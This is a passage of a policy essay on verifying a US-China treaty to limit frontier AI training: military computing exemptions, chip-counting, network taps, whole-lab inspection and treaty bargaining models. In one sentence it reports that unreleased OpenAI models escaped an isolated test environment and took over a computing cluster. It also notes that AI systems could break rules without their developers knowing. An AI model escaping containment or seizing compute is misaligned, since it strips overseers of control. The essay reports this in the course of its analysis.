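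Inspectors with full access to the military hall could probably detect a forbidden training run. But they might also learn which power lines the hall depends on, where its backup systems are, and how its workload rises before an operation. Coe and Vaynman describe secrets like these as "colocated" with the capability a treaty limits. Their argument implies that the air force's government would reject full access and the rival would reject a complete exemption for the tenth hall. To reach a deal, the two sides would have to make the inspections less revealing or the hall less useful for training.

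The theory explains past refusals better than it predicts new ones, because nobody can measure the danger of exposure in advance. Governments can also change their minds about that danger, as Soviet leaders did in the 1980s when they decided their generals had exaggerated the risks of missile inspections. I would therefore treat the theory as a reason to expect refusal under current designs, but not as proof that no design could work.

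Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could do the monitoring and reveal only whether each state was complying. The MIRI agreement rules this out, because its agency must pass everything it learns to both Washington and Beijing. Even without that clause, each government would have to believe that the other had no spies in the agency, which is difficult after the experience in Iraq.

### Did earlier exemptions save treaties or weaken them?

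The strongest states have often negotiated easier terms for themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to put all their nuclear material under international safeguards, but doesn't require this of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civil nuclear plants to inspectors, partly because West Germany and others complained that inspections would burden only their industries. The other four later made their own voluntary offers. Each of the five can leave its military plants off the list of sites open to inspection, and the IAEA inspects only a few of the listed plants.

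This exemption probably helped the treaty more than it harmed it. The safeguards were mainly meant to stop more countries from making bombs, and the five already had them, so inspecting their military plants would have done little to help. Exempting American and Chinese military sites from an AI treaty, by contrast, would leave a gap where the danger is greatest, because those two countries are the most able to build superintelligence.

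The United States obtained another exemption in its Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and wider access. Washington accepted the standard text but excluded activities of "direct national security significance" and any associated places and information, and it alone decides what qualifies. The Senate consented in 2004, and the protocol took effect in 2009. The exclusion made the protocol much easier for the Pentagon to accept, and it did little damage because everyone already knew the United States had nuclear weapons. If China had the same right under an AI treaty, it could truthfully declare its largest training cluster significant to national security and exclude it from inspection.

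The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer comparison, since it bans the same weapons for every member. It lets a state protect secrets during a challenge inspection but gives it no general right to refuse one. Yet the 1998 US law that implements the treaty lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, and it forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad.

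The presidential refusal came 18 months after the Senate's consent, so it did not win that consent. It may have made the law easier to pass, but it also gave every other member an excuse to claim the same right. The harm is hard to judge because no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. International inspectors did watch the US Army destroy its declared chemical weapons, which it finished doing in 2023. The Army could tolerate inspectors at those depots partly because it no longer wanted the weapons.

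Frontier AI differs from chemical weapons because both sides' armed forces want it and it has many uses besides weapons. A broad right to refuse entry to inspectors would therefore damage an AI treaty more than it has damaged the chemical weapons treaty. Each side would expect the other to use that right, and would have to plan for the possibility that any refusal was hiding a secret project. A narrower right might be tolerable. For example, a government could hide what its military chips are running, as long as it let inspectors confirm how many chips there are and that they cannot train a large model.

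### Could inspectors count the chips and ignore the work?

The simplest way to cover military computing would be to let inspectors count military chips without reading any workload records. This would protect battle plans and intelligence, although rivals would still learn something about each other's strength. The count would also help to show that chips missing from civilian data centres had not gone to the armed forces. But inspectors could not tell a permitted use from a forbidden training run by counting chips, so a count would be enough only if the military's share were too small to matter.

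Under the MIRI agreement, almost any useful military quota would be too large, since about 80 H100s could reach the main limit within a year. Plan A has more room for a quota, because it assumes legal projects can outcompete a secret one with 1 or 2 percent of the world's chips. The quota and any hidden chips would together have to fit within that margin. If the two sides gave their militaries 1 percent each and hid another 1 percent each, they would use up the margin.

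Limits on wiring would make a quota safer, because training needs faster connections between chips than running a model does. The MIRI agreement lets its agency restrict these connections. Inspectors could check the cables in a military data hall before the armed forces moved in, seal them, and return occasionally to examine the seals, without needing to see the work done there. A government could still break the seals and rewire the hall, but this would take time and might give the other side some warning.

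### Could the treaty leave small military sites alone?

Another option is to inspect only clusters above a certain size, whoever owns them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) study how states could verify rules on AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. They suggest that a higher threshold, of hundreds of thousands of chips, may be practical. A high threshold would spare many military clusters without giving armed forces a special status, so it would be easier to defend as fair.

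Exempting sites below a size threshold would not work with the MIRI agreement's training limit of 10^24 FLOP. At 40 percent utilization, 5,000 H100s could reach that limit in about six days and about sixteen times that amount in three months. A size threshold would suit a treaty with a much higher limit, as long as a government could not connect several exempt sites and use them as one.

Baker and colleagues also point out that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes. In 2024 researchers linked to the Chinese military described ChatBIT, a military intelligence tool they made by training one of Meta's openly available Llama models, with 13 billion parameters, on about 100,000 military dialogues. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, so if the dialogues averaged 1,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 8 × 10^18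 FLOP. A single H100 could do that in under six hours. This is less than a thousandth of the level at which the MIRI agreement begins monitoring.

The treaty would not prevent an arms race in specialised military AI, so a government worried mainly about Chinese drones or American targeting software would gain little from it. But the blueprints aim to prevent superintelligence, on the assumption that it would require far more computing power than such systems. For that purpose, leaving tools like ChatBIT alone is an advantage, because it gives generals less to object to.

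### Could the armed forces use separate buildings?

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, recommends keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. In the example above, the air force would move out of the tenth hall, and inspectors could have full access to the building without learning anything about the air force's supply flights. Separation would also make the civilian data centre a less legitimate target in a war.

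Giving armed forces their own buildings for computing would be expensive and would reverse some of the Pentagon's recent policy. Armed forces rent commercial clouds partly so that they can use the newest chips and add capacity quickly in an emergency. With their own buildings, they would have to pay for spare chips that sit idle most of the time. Those idle chips would also worry the other side, since they could be used for a secret training run.

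Separating military from civilian computing therefore solves the problem only at civilian sites. It would work best with a small quota and restricted wiring, so that military buildings could run models but not train large ones. The MIRI agreement includes a small step toward separation, a request that states avoid keeping AI chips alongside unrelated computers. This makes inspection easier but does not separate military AI from civilian AI.

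### Would it help to limit only training?

The blueprints already focus on training, which should make them easier for defence ministries to accept. An army could keep using existing models to translate intercepted messages, plan deliveries or search satellite images. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. In August 2025, they saw no clear risk that running existing models would do much to advance superintelligence. This is less reassuring now that models do a growing share of AI research, because a military data centre that only ran models could use them to find better training methods.

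Limiting the treaty to training would also avoid having to inspect weapons. A drone runs a finished model on a few small chips, and an army may own thousands of drones. Harack and colleagues find that detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons face severe political and technical barriers. They rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as very limited today, and still limited after five years of serious work. But they think five years would be enough to make rules on computation in data centres verifiable. In November 2026, Bessent reported an understanding between Trump and Xi on involving a human before any major military operation. That understanding concerns how armies use AI, so it would be harder to verify than rules on computation in data centres.

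A treaty limited to training would still restrict future weapons indirectly, because armed forces could not train more powerful general models to put in them. A defence ministry might accept every safeguard for its secrets and still object to this restriction. Its position would probably depend on whether it expected to be ahead of or behind its rivals without a treaty, and on how much it feared losing control of the models.

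## Is the verification technology ready, and does it need to be?

Generals and companies would find inspection easier to accept if a sealed device did the checking and revealed only whether a site had followed the rules. Engineers have designed such devices and built a few prototypes, but no government could rely on them today. Critics conclude that a treaty would have to wait. Defenders answer that human inspectors can do the checking in the meantime. That may be true, but using inspectors makes the entry terms much harsher.

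Governments depend mostly on what developers report about themselves. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), rules in the EU, the United States and China all include self-reporting, which cannot replace outside checks. Baker and colleagues explain that those checks would have to establish that declared computing was what its owner said it was, that the known data centres did nothing else, and that there are no hidden data centres. No single method establishes all three.

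### What can each method show?

| Method | What it can show | Maturity in late 2026 | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts, cameras and seals | How many chips a site has, and whether any have left | Ready, given physical access | The site's layout and stock of chips |
| On-chip reporting | A chip's rough location, and perhaps which code it is running | Some features are on sale, but not secure enough against a hostile state | Little, unless someone breaks the security |
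| Monitoring of network traffic | Whether data flows look like training or inference | Small pilots | Traffic volumes, or the contents if a device leaks |
| Re-running samples of work | Whether the work matches its description | Small pilots; no full-scale trusted data centre | Code, data and weights, unless the machine is secure |
| Access to records and staff | What people did and why | Ready, given permission | Nearly everything |

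Inspectors could start counting chips immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how they would visit a data centre, count its chips, and install cameras to make sure none are removed.

A chip could also report its own location. A remote server sends it a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored in the hardware. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, and several servers together can narrow down its location. But the method fails if someone extracts the key, because another device could then answer in the chip's place.

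Chips might also provide evidence of how they are used. Nvidia already sells chips with Confidential Computing, a feature that isolates a program and lets outsiders confirm which code is running. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually give the clearest view of chip use, but they describe the security problems as severe, partly because the chips' supplier has to be trusted. The United States and China would each have to trust data from chips designed by the other's companies, such as Huawei and Nvidia.

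Putting a separate security processor beside each chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it, might avoid this. In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. That time has passed, and the pilots that developers describe use simpler equipment.

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that tapping the links between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data centre's cost, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. The connections inside the building carry far more data, so they are harder to tap.

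Inspectors could also restrict traffic without reading it. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. A connection limited to 10 megabytes a second would still let the chips send text answers to users, but sending one training update for a trillion-parameter model would take about 28 hours, at one byte per parameter. This approach needs no access to code and would probably require only minor changes to existing equipment.

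Restricting traffic between groups of chips would work badly with the MIRI agreement because the agreement's limits are so low. A single group of 128 H100s could reach the main limit of 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months, and the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP in 23 days, without exchanging anything with other groups. If the main limit were a hundred times higher, one group would need about 60 years to reach it. Training methods that exchange updates less often would weaken the restriction whatever the limit.

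*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper, combines network taps with re-running. The inspected site keeps the recorded traffic and gives inspectors only a hash of each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. Inspectors later pick some records at random, which the site must enter into a secure machine. The machine repeats the work and discloses only what the two sides agreed in advance, such as whether the results match.

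Random sampling requires checking surprisingly little of a data centre's work. A data centre with 100,000 H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP a year at 40 percent utilization, so a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP would be about 0.08 percent of that. If f is the forbidden share and n is the number of random samples, the chance of sampling the forbidden run at least once is 1 − (1 − f)^n. About 3,800 samples of one chip-hour each, out of some 876 million chip-hours a year, would make that chance 95 percent.

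Trusting the machine that does the re-running is much harder. Its host worries that it will leak code and weights, while the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to approve everything. Scher and Thiergart call the mutually trusted computing this requires "a tall order". *A System Overview* describes a system that uses cross-checks and physical monitoring instead of digital parts that both sides must trust, but somebody would still have to guard the equipment.

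Whistleblowers and interviews can reveal things that no device can, such as why a company ran an experiment. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes and interviews as relatively simple, and both have precedents. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal those people are, and how well they lie. A secret run that needs hundreds of engineers is much riskier for a violator than one that needs ten carefully chosen engineers.

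### How soon could the devices be ready?

Harack and colleagues say that rules on AI development in data centres cannot be verified today, but they think states could verify them "within a few years if serious efforts are made". One way would be to build special-purpose monitoring hardware, install it in data centres, and create a separate data centre that both sides have checked.

They based their estimate on cautious assumptions, namely that developers can train one model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover even that work. A treaty that covered only large civilian data centres should be easier to verify.

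Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features inside the chips
- network taps
- sensors, such as power meters, combined with re-running
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They think each layer could verify compliance on its own if fully developed, so a cheater would have to evade all six. They also found a plausible solution to every implementation problem they identified. But they expect that a determined state could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, so for now verification would rely on the three layers that depend on people. They studied only large projects, so they are not as optimistic about verifying a limit as low as the MIRI agreement's.

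Scher and Thiergart think states could probably verify many AI agreements even if they needed to very soon, given enough political will. They also write that the vast majority of the methods they studied need years of research first, but they think physical access can often replace the missing technology. For example, inspectors who can walk around a data centre do not need a technical method for verifying where its chips are.

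These three studies are less independent than they look. Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the MIRI agreement, is an author of two of them, and Miles Brundage is an author of both the Harack and Baker studies. The newer *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) has a broader set of authors, from the United States, China and Europe. It discusses verification based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and reports that the mechanisms "vary in maturity" and that finding mutually acceptable ones will take more research, testing and contact with governments and industry. The paper suggests that Chinese and American experts can discuss the subject together, but it commits neither government to anything.

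Practical work is still small in scale. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the company's pilot, which applies network taps and re-running to one rack of Nvidia H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, operates a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. Talks at the *AViD Workshop 2026* covered confidential computing, re-running, sensors and zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a company prove it had followed a rule without revealing anything else. Researchers do not seem to have settled on one design.

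In August IFP, an American think tank, recommended a consortium of government and industry to develop verification technology, along with test sites, prizes and a fully verifiable data centre. These are roughly the serious efforts that Harack and colleagues had in mind, so their "few years" start only once somebody funds this work at scale. If a large programme began in 2027 and took three to five years, the devices would be ready between 2030 and 2032, one to three years after Washington would propose its deal under Plan A, in 2029.

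*Plan A*'s own assessment is no more encouraging. Friedman reports that it rates core work on physical inspection, the integrity of reporting, large-scale monitoring and protection against side channels as not started or not on track. Side channels are unintended routes, such as power use, through which a machine can leak information. In a post suggesting further work on *Plan A*, one of its authors says that parts of the equipment for confining data centres to inference are in progress but more needs doing. Even so, the scenario goes from prototypes to near-total accounting of the world's AI chips in about three years, which Friedman reasonably finds too fast.

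### What do inspectors need when the devices fail?

Suppose a treaty bans training at a particular data centre. If taps and secure re-running both worked, foreign inspectors could guard the equipment and learn only that the samples matched. If the taps worked but nobody trusted the re-running machine, the inspectors would need to examine some of the code themselves. If the taps were unreliable too, they would need the company's records, access to its staff and perhaps the right to visit unannounced. The rule would be the same in each case, but the company would have to reveal much more if the technology didn't work.

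Most of the entry terms can therefore be verified despite immature technology, but the immaturity makes them harder to accept. Scher and colleagues hope to reduce inspections as devices improve, so a state that joined the MIRI agreement would face the most intrusive inspections first, before it had seen whether the other side abused them. A promise of lighter inspections in five years might not persuade a sceptical Senate or the Chinese security services.

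Better devices would help most with a FLOP limit, because a sealed machine could check quantities without revealing methods. They would help less with chip consolidation, which hardly needs them, or with a research ban, which would need human judgment however good the devices were.

### How would whole-lab inspection work?

Whole-lab inspection uses people to make up for immature verification devices. In August 2026, AI Frontiers argued that the United States and China could begin with equipment that AI companies already have, and credited the idea to Dan Hendrycks. This proposal is the strongest reply to the claim that a treaty must wait for the technology to mature.

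A government would first slow its own companies and put inspectors inside them, probably after a domestic political shock. It would then offer to exchange inspectors with the other government, so that Chinese inspectors would work in American companies and American inspectors in Chinese ones. The inspectors would have broad physical access to laboratories and data centres, and read-only accounts for viewing the companies' internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use.

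According to AI Frontiers, most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and save logs of the jobs that run on their chips. Inspectors would start with the jobs that use the most computing power and check whether their purpose is legal. They could use AI agents to search the other records for suspicious activity, then question the people involved and examine the hardware. Meanwhile, auditors would check chip makers' sales records for signs of hidden sites.

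Inspections could enforce rules that a chip monitor cannot. Inspectors could see which skills a post-training dataset is meant to improve, and block the release of a model that had become much more capable while permitting training that only made it safer. They could also check that a company limits how long its AI agents work without supervision, or that no agent can start a training run by itself.

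### Are there enough inspectors?

Inspecting the data centres would take about a thousand people, which is feasible. Keeping one post filled day and night takes about five people, so keeping two inspectors on duty at each of the world's 60-odd giant sites would take about 600. Visiting another 3,200 sites in pairs for one day a month would take about 380 more, each working 200 days a year. At $500,000 each, the inspectors would cost $500 million a year, less than 0.1 percent of what the biggest American technology companies are spending on computing clusters this year.

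Company records would be harder to cover. A company with 5,000 employees would produce about 40,000 hours of screen recordings every working day, and 50 inspectors watching for eight hours each would see 1 percent of them. Sampling works less well here than with chips, because someone who watches an hour of an engineer's screen may not recognise a violation. The inspectors would have to understand frontier research, read code, speak the right language and pass their own government's security checks. Many of the people who could do this already work for AI companies.

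Neither government has such a force ready. IFP recommends giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the main American testing body, at least $84 million a year for all its work, about a sixth of the cost of those thousand inspectors. Asia Society writes that Beijing still has no body with clear authority to assess the risks of frontier AI.

AI agents could read far more records than human inspectors can, but the two sides would have to settle whose agents to use. If Chinese inspectors used OpenAI's own model to search OpenAI's records, they would depend on the company they were inspecting. If they brought a Chinese model, it could search for trade secrets as efficiently as it searched for violations. Both sides might agree to run an open model on a sealed machine that could release only brief findings, but they would again face the problem of building a machine that both governments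 trust.

### Could inspectors find a project outside the companies?

Whole-lab inspection is weakest against a secret project that has no connection to the inspected companies. Inspectors could read every message at DeepSeek without learning about a data centre run by a Chinese intelligence agency. AI Frontiers relies on chip records to rule this out, but those records would leave a gap. Plan A's supplement on covert projects, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates that a competent Chinese effort begun a year ahead could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power before the deal without giving Washington unambiguous evidence.

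Inspection might even make the hidden chips more useful. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A points out that if officials from both countries sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would know about any extremely efficient new algorithm and could secretly run it on their own hidden chips. This is worse than an ordinary leak of trade secrets, because inspections meant to prevent secret projects would supply them with methods.

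But inspectors inside companies would also make it harder to staff a secret project. They would notice if a dozen leading researchers left for unexplained government jobs, or if a company kept sending engineers to an undeclared site. A government could avoid this by recruiting people the inspectors had never met, though it would probably get a weaker team.

AI Frontiers also argues that if a country refused inspection, its rival could slow it down with export controls or sabotage. That might work, but it would mean coercing a country outside the deal, and it would not help inspectors find a hidden site in a country that had joined.

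### Could people follow research done by AI?

Inspectors can question a human researcher about an experiment, but AI agents might run thousands of experiments before anyone asked about them. IFP cites statements from the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that they expect AI research to be fully automated by 2028, and a simple forecast by the research organisation METR that AI will do more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. At that point even a complete log could be useless, because no human could read it in time.

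AI Frontiers would deal with this by restricting automated research itself. If agents must stop regularly for approval and cannot start training runs, research slows enough for inspectors to follow it. This is sensible if the inspections begin early enough. But whole-lab inspection then depends on a development ceiling that limits how companies may use their best models, and a government might object to the ceiling even if it tolerated the inspectors.

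The reliability of the logs also depends on the company's control of its own systems. IFP describes an incident in July 2026 in which several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and took over one of the company's computing clusters. Even an inspector allowed to read everything would see only what the company's systems had recorded. If an AI system broke the rules without its developer's knowledge, interviewing loyal employees would not help much either.

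### A political obstacle in place of a technical one

Whole-lab inspection still answers engineers who doubt that the verification technology is ready. If the United States and China agreed to this much access, they could probably verify a pause in large training runs at their known companies within months. AI Frontiers concludes that only political will is missing, which concedes a lot to the critics, who doubt the will at least as much as the technology. Washington has not accepted even Chinese inspectors who would only count chips, and whole-lab inspection would also let them read research notes. That would still be hard to accept, though less so if, as some argue, many of these secrets already leak.

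Intrusive inspection would make more sense as an emergency measure than as a normal entry term. If both governments suddenly wanted a pause, inspectors could enforce it while engineers finished the verification devices, then give up most of their access. According to AI Frontiers, inspections could support a slowdown for many years, during which better tools would arrive. The treaty would need to set a date or a test for the change, because a government with access to its rival's laboratories would have little reason to declare the devices good enough.

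Working verification devices would not remove the need for trust. Astral Codex Ten presents Plan A as "trustless", meaning the deal should be worthwhile for each side even if the other cheats as hard as it can. Friedman replies that both sides would still have to trust the initial declarations, the handling of evidence and disputes, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, and the rules for classifying activities. They would also have to trust each other not to use inspections for spying.

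Friedman's list mixes problems that technology can reduce with others it cannot. Sales records can test a declaration, and random checks can expose faulty hardware. But if a monitoring system wrongly reported a violation at one site in a thousand each month, it would raise about three false alarms a month across 3,200 sites. No device could settle whether an alarm in Guizhou justified a surprise inspection. The two governments would have to agree on that, probably while they were in dispute over something else.

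Some researchers think better technology would by itself bring governments closer to a deal. In the Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties*, Tim Fist says that seismic monitoring made agreements such as the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty possible. The treaty's monitoring network has since detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. Yet the treaty is still not in force, and the United States and China, which signed it in 1996, have not ratified it.

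Specialists in AI verification are divided too. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that about 40 people at a workshop to plan the technology agreed that the lack of robust verification helps make an AI arms race look inevitable. They reached no clear consensus on how far a finished, well-tested system would change political leaders' decisions.

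## Why would either power accept a development ceiling, and could side payments help?

A development ceiling would bar both the United States and China from training AI models above a fixed limit. This would make extra chips much less useful, so the country with more of them would lose more. With mutual inspections of data centres, both countries would lose some secrecy, but the United States would still be ahead.

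Rules milder than a development ceiling barely affect who leads. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that America has about ten times China's computing power and that concrete safety proposals would shift the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. A ceiling could set America back far more, which helps explain why most people who want a pause want China to pause too.

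### Who would lead under each blueprint?

The MIRI agreement would roughly freeze the present order, in which the best models are American. One critic of the AI Futures Project's plan puts the American lead in model quality at perhaps eight months. China would have to accept being slightly behind for as long as the treaty lasted, possibly for decades, while the United States would give up its chance to turn its lead into a decisive one.

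Plan A would let China catch up. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the plan means the leading power restraining itself to get a deal, and one of its four principles includes letting other countries reach the frontier. According to Forethought, the United States' share of the world's AI computing power in the scenario falls from 80 percent before the deal to 35 percent by 2040, while China's rises from 8 to 20 percent and everyone else's from 12 to 45 percent. America's advantage over China shrinks from ten to one to less than two to one, and it also loses its lead in methods because developers have to publish their research. Forethought's Tom Davidson, who is sympathetic to the plan overall, would like a version that keeps more of the current balance.

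The features of Plan A that attract Beijing would put Washington off. Friedman sees the same dilemma in reverse, since Beijing would see terms that preserved a decisive American advantage as containment enforced by technology. Both governments could sincerely fear uncontrolled AI and still find no terms they both preferred to racing.

Both halves of the dilemma appeared over one weekend in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a global slowdown, which he acknowledged would require Chinese cooperation. In the essay, he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad, as *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation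 and vicious competition", according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026). The day before, Trump had played down the idea of slowing, saying that America was ahead and "whoever wins AI, wins".

Amodei runs a company and could not negotiate a treaty with China. Still, he asked China in his essay to help slow AI down while America kept China short of chips, and it is hard to see what Beijing would have gained by agreeing.

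Some American opponents of a treaty have the opposite worry, that China would agree too readily. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that Beijing strongly prefers arms control for AI. They say that China expects to cheat while American courts make American companies obey, and that because China is behind, it benefits from "slowing everyone else down" while it speeds up. They conclude that the United States should develop AI as fast as possible and deny China chips, equipment and talent.

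Most of this argument depends on China cheating. If China secretly kept training above the limit, it might overtake the United States, and the treaty would be as bad for America as Dodge and Hochberg say. If China complied, it would also stop at the limit, so it could at most narrow the gap with the United States. That would still be a real loss for Washington, but a much smaller one. Dodge and Hochberg also offer little evidence that Beijing wants a ceiling. They cite its 2025 action plan, which called for international cooperation and regulation, and China has not proposed a limit on training since.

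### A worked example

A state will join an agreement only if it expects to do at least as well inside as outside. This is the participation condition. The numbers below are invented only to show how it works.

Suppose a race to advanced AI would produce benefits worth 100 in total, of which the leader expects 70 and the follower 30. But with probability q, the race ends in disaster and both get nothing, so its expected value to the two together is 100 × (1 − q). A treaty removes that risk but slows development, so it yields only 80.

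A deal is possible only if 80 is at least 100 × (1 − q), so q must be at least 20 percent. Below that, no treaty can give both sides as much as they expect from racing.

If q is 30 percent, the race is worth 70 in total. The leader needs at least 70 × 0.7 = 49 from the treaty, and the follower needs 30 × 0.7 = 21. The treaty's 80 covers both with 10 to spare. But an equal split would give the leader only 40, so the follower would have to transfer at least 9 for the leader to accept.

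| What the two sides believe | Leader needs | Follower needs | Total | Can 80 cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both put q at 10 percent | 63 | 27 | 90 | No |
| Both put q at 20 percent | 56 | 24 | 80 | Only just |
| Both put q at 30 percent | 49 | 21 | 70 | Yes |
| Leader says 10 percent, follower 30 | 63 | 21 | 84 | No |
| Leader says 30 percent, follower 10 | 49 | 27 | 76 | Yes |
| Both say 30 percent, but the follower expects half the winnings | 49 | 35 | 84 | No |

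If the leader puts the risk at 10 percent and the follower puts it at 30, they need 84 between them, and no split satisfies both. If those estimates are reversed, a deal is possible, because the leader has more to gain from the race and its estimate therefore matters more. Fear of the risk in Washington would thus help a treaty more than the same fear in Beijing. Trump's remark about winning suggests that Washington's estimate is low, though a crisis might change it. A leader who put the risk at zero would need the full 70, bringing the total to 91 even if the follower still put the risk at 30 percent.

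The last row is about confidence in winning. The critic of the AI Futures Project's plan doubts that China will see itself as losing, since it already leads in areas including electric cars, batteries, rare earths, industrial robots and electricity production. If the leader expects 70 percent of the winnings and the follower expects 50, their expectations add up to 120 percent, and q has to reach a third before a treaty can satisfy both. One of the plan's authors conceded in reply that if China did catch up, or didn't realise that a few months could be fatal, the argument that it would want a deal would be undermined. But then the United States would have more reason to want one.

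Plan A's near-equal outcome would be hard for the leader to accept. In the example, the leader would accept an equal split without compensation only if it put q at 43 percent or more. Kokotajlo, who wrote Plan A, puts q well above that. He thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on us under current conditions, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 percent. On those estimates, racing is worth less than 50, so the leader needs less than 35 from a treaty. A treaty worth 100 if it succeeds is worth 85 after allowing for the 15 percent risk, and an equal split would give the leader 42.5. The plan therefore makes sense for America given Kokotajlo's beliefs, but an American government with a more typical level of worry would want compensation.

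Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that the treaty's value of 80 is far too low. If powerful AI is close, he says, the surplus is massive enough to satisfy everyone, and even the slower path brings triple-digit economic growth and cures for cancer by 2035. Raising the treaty's value to 90 would cover the two failures at 84 in the table. This argument works less well for military power than for wealth, because one country's military advantage is the other's disadvantage. A richer America might still refuse a deal that made China its military equal.

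The example leaves out cheating, which would lower the treaty's value to whichever side expected to be cheated. It also assumes each government acts as one person. Kokotajlo says American citizens also have reason to want a ceiling because a president could use superintelligence to become a dictator. That is a good reason for Congress and the public, but possibly not for the president who has to make the offer.

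### Would a bigger American lead help?

Anthropic argues for extending the lead before bargaining. It says that when rivals are close, companies feel pressure to release models without proper precautions, and governments hesitate to regulate. A large lead would relieve that pressure and give Washington leverage to win Beijing's cooperation. Anthropic cites an estimate that, with tighter controls, America could have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, likewise see a short period in which democracies can pull ahead.

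The worked example supports part of this. With q at 30 percent, if the leader expected 90 of the 100 instead of 70, the follower would settle for 7 instead of 21. But the leader would demand 63 instead of 49, so the total would still be 70. When both sides agree about the risk, a bigger lead gives the leader better terms but doesn't make a deal more likely.

When the two powers disagree about the risk, the size of the lead matters. Suppose the leader puts the risk at 10 percent and the follower puts it at 30. In a 50–50 race they need 80 between them, which is the most the treaty can cover. They need 84 in a 70–30 race and 88 in a 90–10 race. If the leader is less worried than the follower, a larger lead makes a deal harder to reach.

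A lead might also lower the risk itself by giving companies time for safety work. If q fell from 30 to 15 percent, the race would be worth 85, and neither side would have much reason to sign a treaty worth 80. Anthropic could fairly call that a success. The lead would be a failure if it only made Americans feel safer, or if companies spent the extra time building more powerful models instead of testing the ones they had.

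Kokotajlo now suggests that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He says Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing America would slow China too. Anthropic's evidence about distillation fits this, because a laboratory that learns from American models can't copy a model that hasn't been built. But the effect should weaken as China gets closer to the frontier and learns to do more by itself. A senator would have to be quite confident that China would slow down too before voting for America to go first.

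### Would a fair bargain stay fair?

Suppose the two sides sign at a q of 30 percent and agree to split the 80 as 50 for the leader and 30 for the follower. Both do better than they would by racing. Five years later the follower has caught up, most of the benefits are still to come, and a new race would be a 50–50 contest from which each side could expect 35. The follower therefore demands at least 5 more, which leaves the leader with 45 at most.

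But the leader could have had 49 by racing at the start. If it sees this coming, it will refuse to sign, even though both preferred some split to racing. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The follower would like to promise that it won't ask for more later, but once it is stronger, nothing makes it keep the promise. One solution is for the leader to take at least 4 before the balance changes.

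Ukraine is a painful example. In the 1990s it sent the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory to Russia in return for security assurances, reactor fuel and money. Twenty years later, when Russia was much stronger and Ukraine no longer had the warheads, Russia seized Crimea despite the assurances.

Under Plan A, the balance between the two powers would keep changing. Alexander notes that if America's economy grew by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, America's economy would become nine times larger relative to China's over ten years. The plan would use tradable permits for computing power to limit growth to one doubling a year. That would prevent one economy from pulling far ahead, but only if both governments kept agreeing to the limit every year, even as one of them lost out because of it.

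The temptation to leave would grow too. The plan halts improvements in AI software around 2030 but keeps adding chips, so by Davidson's reading the world has about a hundred times as much computing power by 2033 and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster, so it would happen about 25 times faster if the deal broke down in 2033 and about 600 times faster if it broke down in 2040. A country that left secretly could win before the other noticed.

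Plan A's remedy, destroying the new data centres, would at most restore the old balance in chips. Nobody can take back published research, so China would keep everything it had learned. Davidson also points out that each country has older chips in storage, in the proportions it had before the deal. If the United States cheated and China carried out its threat, both would lose their new data centres, and China would go from about half as much computing power as America to a tenth. Washington would know that Beijing had good reason not to carry out the threat.

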